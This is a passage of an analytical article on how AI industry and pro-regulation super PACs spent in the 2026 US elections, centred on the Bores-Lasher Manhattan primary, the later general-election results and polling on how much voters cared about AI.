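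Larsen's account supports Bores on how the fight began. Larsen said he got involved as a direct result of threats "to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation, and Public First's first money for Bores came about two months after Think Big's first ad. Bores was less convincing about who had joined him. Guardrails Alliance, the group that best fits his description of teachers and tech workers, pledged a little over 1% of the total supporting Bores. Most of the rest came from undisclosed donors, people at Anthropic and Larsen.

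Bores's campaign avoided talking about the groups linked to Anthropic. He could have publicly asked them to stop spending, but if they had agreed, he would have had only his own campaign's funds against Think Big's millions. Their spending let Think Big run an ad calling him "bought and sold" and cite real money as evidence. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said that Anthropic and its allies had spent millions on Bores exactly as his group had predicted "from day one", but he didn't mention that his group's own attack had helped bring that money in.

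### The result

Lasher ended election night with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State (2026). Schlossberg got 11%, followed by Nina Schwalbe. Bores conceded and told his supporters they had "made a mark" people would remember.

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, first elected to Congress in 1992, endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). Lasher had worked for years in New York government and had close ties to the city's political establishment. Rogelberg reported that former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him, and Nguyen writes that the money came through Bloomberg's super PAC.

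Counting only the AI groups, Bores had a spending advantage of more than two to one. But Bloomberg's $10 million and Think Big's $8.15 million add up to about $18 million, nearly as much as the $19.4 million for Bores. Other groups also spent money in New York, so this comparison is rough, but Bores did not have an overwhelming financial advantage over everyone working against him in the race he lost.

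Lasher gave Democrats little reason to prefer Bores on AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centers. A week before the vote, Carson told Brown and colleagues that his group wanted Bores to win but that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too".

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken a strong interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. This was credible because neither AI camp had spent heavily to elect him.

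### The effect of each side's money

People on several sides of the race thought the attacks had helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Encode favors AI regulation, so Calvin had reason to say this. But Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who was supporting Lasher, said in *ai spending reshapes race to replace* (2026) that he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was "in cahoots" with Bores. He said Bores had gained a national platform and was better known in the district than ever.

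The fight almost certainly made Bores better known, but it's much harder to say whether the ads themselves won him votes. National outlets began covering the race as a battle over AI after Jobs and Democracy PAC entered it in February, according to The Verge (2026). That coverage reached people who may never have seen an ad. The attack ads could have lost Bores votes among people who watched them while coverage of the attacks gained him votes elsewhere, and his final vote share doesn't separate the two effects.

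Bores's rise in the polls is weaker evidence that the spending helped him because Lasher rose at least as much. From Public First's own March poll to primary day, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 20. From Leading the Future's, Bores gained 24 and Lasher gained 33. Undecided voters were settling on the two front-runners as Schlossberg lost support, and some of that shift would have happened without any AI money.

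The late spending for Bores had the least visible effect. He was level with Lasher on May 21. His supporters then spent about $14 million more, but the money produced no visible lead, and he lost by four points. An extra ad probably does little to sway voters who have already seen dozens. The spending may still have prevented a larger defeat, since Think Big spent roughly another $4 million against him in June and Lasher had Bloomberg's help.

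AI may also have been a poor issue for moving votes. In a June 2025 poll cited by Janssen, 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. Rogelberg reports that national research by Blue Rose Research found AI rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue, but still ranking only 29th out of 39. The New Yorker's informal canvass of the district found people just as concerned about the cost of living, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party as about AI. Even a Manhattan Democrat who cared most about AI safety was choosing between two front-runners who had both put their names to the same law.

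## Whether the race changed what politicians risk

Both networks spent on the Bores race partly to influence politicians who were not on the ballot in Manhattan. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they pushed AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help. By November 2026 lawmakers had less reason to fear Leading the Future than a year earlier, but the New York race was only one of the causes.

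### The legislator's calculation

Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill and worries about her next election. Call the chance that the industry attacks her *p*, and the drop in her chance of winning if it does *L*. Friendly money then arrives with probability *q* and restores *S* of what she lost. On average, sponsoring the bill costs her

*p* × (*L* − *q* × *S*)

and she should go ahead if the bill is worth more to her than that.

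Some invented numbers show how the two networks could change her mind. If she puts the chance of an attack at 10% and thinks an attack would cut her chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the bill lowers her expected chance of winning by 2 points. If she then sees the industry attack a colleague and raises her estimate to 50%, the expected loss grows to 10 points. If she is also 80% sure that supporters would step in and win back 15 of the 20 points, the expected loss falls to 4 points.

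An attack on one assemblyman could therefore affect legislators in every state, because each could raise her estimate of *p*. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) presented his race as a test that would show every other politician whether anyone could check AI at all. His supporters used the same argument when they asked for donations. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he started giving because he didn't want politicians to keep quiet for fear of a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity".

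Carson responded by trying to raise *q*. A week after the defeat, he promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios. This promise can reassure a legislator only if she believes that the money will come, that it will arrive in time and that it won't lose her votes.

The New York race gave her good reason to believe the money would come, because Public First spent about $15 million there on a candidate who wasn't sure to win. But it can't do that often. Five more races at the same price would cost almost as much as the $80 million its nonprofit says it had raised by the end of June, so Public First can afford to keep its promise only if the industry seldom attacks anyone.

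The race was less encouraging on the other two conditions. Most of the support came late, and Bores's rivals used it against him. A legislator watching from another state could reasonably conclude that *S* was small.

She might also doubt that *L* was large. If the attack made Bores a contender, as several people involved in the race believed, being a target is less frightening. Lasher co-sponsored the same law, drew no such attack and won, so she could more cautiously decide to support a bill but let someone else lead it.

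### Readings of the defeat

Leading the Future got the result it had spent money to achieve. Kovacevich thought Public First and its allies were trying to explain away an embarrassment, and said in the Politico article that Encode reprinted, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." In the same article, Carson conceded "a tactical defeat" but claimed a "strategic victory" because the race had shown how much money the AI safety movement could raise.

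Leading the Future didn't advertise its success or threaten the next candidate, as it probably would have if the attack had worked as a deterrent. Its election-night statement didn't mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else. Some politicians didn't seem frightened. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won his state Senate race on the same day Bores lost.

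Leading the Future also lost a planned second gift of $25 million from Greg Brockman, who withdrew it partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, according to Curi. Carson has claimed that pressure from his super PACs led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. That may be partly true, but the staff revolt is a simpler explanation for Brockman's decision.

In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million in the fight over Bores. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge suggested that the New York primary might have forced the industry to avoid public attention. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen gave him a broader explanation, that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers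 and fear for their jobs.

Leading the Future's preference for safe seats also predated the Bores result. In the March primaries it spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Texas Republicans with Trump's endorsement who won without a runoff, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. The attack on Bores was an exception, so the group's caution in the fall was largely a return to its usual practice. The New York race probably discouraged it from making another such exception.

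The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory because Leading the Future's attack had turned a race that should have been sleepy into national news. Bores said in his concession speech that the example set that night was "very much not the one they intended". Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had seen a boost for Bores nine days after the group named him. The day before the vote, Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued that the crypto industry's methods don't work for AI. Even Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, since Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centers.

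The evidence supports this reading more strongly for publicity than for policy, because much else had changed between November 2025 and June 2026. The White House had taken more interest in regulating the most powerful models, and OpenAI had begun to support tougher state laws and mandatory federal reviews. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Carson himself cited concern about what models such as Mythos and Claude Fable could do as another reason for the new AI bills he was seeing in Congress.

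Rogelberg's article treated the race as a failure for both camps. Leading the Future hadn't kept a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Kovacevich said Public First had wanted to be able "to say they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". That judgment was fair in June but not by November, when voters elected Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California to the House. Public First had supported both men, who had written AI bills in their state legislatures.

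Candidates could also have learned from the defeat to avoid AI money of any kind. Curi reported in October that taking it had "grown complicated". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, Leading the Future had supported more than 40 candidates by then, and candidates cannot refuse a super PAC's help.

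None of this measures deterrence directly. If a legislator quietly dropped a bill after seeing the first ads against Bores, no spending report or election result would show it.

### Public First's other races

Public First took more risks than its opponent in the March primaries. It spent $1.62 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) called the network's results mixed, at a point when Foushee led by just over 1,000 votes. Its three candidates in Texas, the Republicans Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, all went to runoffs. Transformer described the network as giving up easy wins to spend where its money might decide a race, though Allred and Mealer had little public record on AI.

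Those bets mostly succeeded at first. By early July, CNBC counted 11 races in which Public First had backed a candidate, and Bores was the only one who had lost. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Carson said Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms.

In November, Public First's results differed by party. The table gives the general-election results that *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists for the two networks, except Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

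| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7), Scott Wiener (California 11) | |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2), Scott Singer (Florida 25), Alex Mealer (Texas 9) |
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25) | |
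| Leading the Future, Republicans | | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1) |

Some of Public First's sums were large for a House race. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican whom Rutinel unseated, and $960,000 to help Marques in his primary. Public First also spent $263,000 to help Ricketts in his primary, but it can claim little credit for his victory because the Fairshake crypto network then spent $13.5 million against his opponent.

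### Why the win rates are weak evidence

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, by some measures their best result since Watergate. Guessing that every Democrat in the table would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates, so either network's money can explain very little of the results.

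Safe seats distort the record in the other direction. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of 93 races, but White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The same caution applies to Leading the Future's 25 primary winners and Public First's 10, though several of Public First's winners had close races.

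Hashim and Gage disagree about how many of Leading the Future's races were competitive. Hashim counted one, in South Carolina, while Gage counted three and said the group had lost them all. Gage also distinguished Moskowitz's win from the group's victories in safe seats. Adding his race to Gage's three would make the group's record one win in four.

The spending totals differ as well, for several reasons:

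- Gage, using Transformer's tracker, put AI super PAC spending at $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. Stan, using White's tracker, gave $79 million. The trackers probably disagree about which groups count as AI groups.
- Curi reported $48 million for the safety side in mid-October, more than Gage's figure three weeks later, because her total included individual donors as well as groups.
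- White's $250 million combines AI with the crypto industry, which spent about $170 million of it. More than $64 million went on a single race, the Ohio Senate election that Sherrod Brown won.
- For Graham's campaign in South Carolina, Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records, White reported nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff, and Stan reported $4.8 million.

By Gage's figures, the $19.4 million spent supporting Bores was about 44% of all pro-regulation super PAC spending in the cycle. These groups therefore spent much less per race outside New York, and their record there can't show what another $15 million campaign would do.

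Weak evidence about votes can still change how politicians behave. Hashim expected members of Congress to be "less fearful" of Leading the Future after its losses, and they only need to know that it lost to react this way. White made a similar argument about crypto, whose influence in Congress depends heavily on lawmakers' fear. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the cycle and has promised to return in 2028, so a legislator who sponsors a bill in 2027 can't assume that *p* is zero.

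### Making AI money a liability

Two other groups tried to make it riskier for politicians to side with the industry. Guardrails Alliance, which had also backed Bores, had raised $11.7 million by October across its super PAC and 501(c)(4). Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, led Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups concentrated on defeating candidates in the general election. In a statement Gage quoted, Guardrails Alliance said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic".

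Public First tries to make sponsoring a bill less risky for legislators, while these groups make opposing one riskier. Their approach avoids the trouble Bores had with his supporters, because a friendly candidate doesn't have to explain who paid for an ad against an industry ally. Leading the Future used a similar approach in Manhattan, from the opposite side.

Gage credits the groups with 11 defeats from 11 targets. Jon Husted, the Republican who lost to Brown in Ohio, was on both lists, so the groups had ten different targets. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for the party. One of them was Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had supported with $509,000 in her primary and Guardrails Alliance opposed with $612,000 in the general election. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles. The national swing can't explain his defeat, but this is only one race, and local issues may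 have decided it.

Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance set a stricter test before the election. She told Curi it was whether candidates who took AI industry money and opposed real regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly understand this as a central factor in their defeat. Such candidates lost in several races, but there's little evidence that people saw this as a central factor, because voters had so many other reasons to reject Republicans.

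The strategy carries risks for its own side too. Some Democrats warned that opposing fellow Democrats could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. And if voters come to dislike all AI money, they may not make an exception for Public First, whose best-known donors work at Anthropic. There were already signs of this in the March primaries in Illinois, where AI and crypto super PACs seldom mentioned their industries in their ads, but Fortune (2026) still called their involvement a "lightning rod".

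### How much voters cared

Whether any of these threats works depends partly on how many people base their vote on AI. The poll results seem to conflict sharply, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

| Poll | What it asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5%, including data centers |
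| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centers were a factor in your vote | 56% said crucial or major |

The October figures come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the exit poll result comes from Gage. The Times/Siena question allowed only one answer, so the 22% of respondents who named the economy could not also name AI, while the exit poll let people call any number of issues major. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cited the same 56% in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* and noted that more people named other factors, including government corruption and the cost of living.

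The exit poll also combined AI and data centers in one question. A voter angry about a server farm near her house may have no opinion on safety rules for the most powerful models. Data centers were a strong local issue, since voters opposed them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but a legislator can't infer from those votes how her constituents feel about a law like the RAISE Act.

Campaign professionals thought AI was worth spending money on. Hashim and colleagues reported that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending. In almost half of the key battleground races, the party's House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in the online messages it uses to tell outside groups what to advertise. Many of these messages attacked Republicans over tax breaks for data center developers, so they are better evidence that AI had become a useful line of attack than that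 voters wanted safety legislation.

Carson thinks a small group can be enough. He described politics as "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compared AI to gun safety and abortion, which have swung elections without being a top-five issue for most people. Those issues have organized supporters who vote on them year after year. AI had almost none at the previous election, and a legislator deciding on a bill now has to guess how many it will have by 2028.
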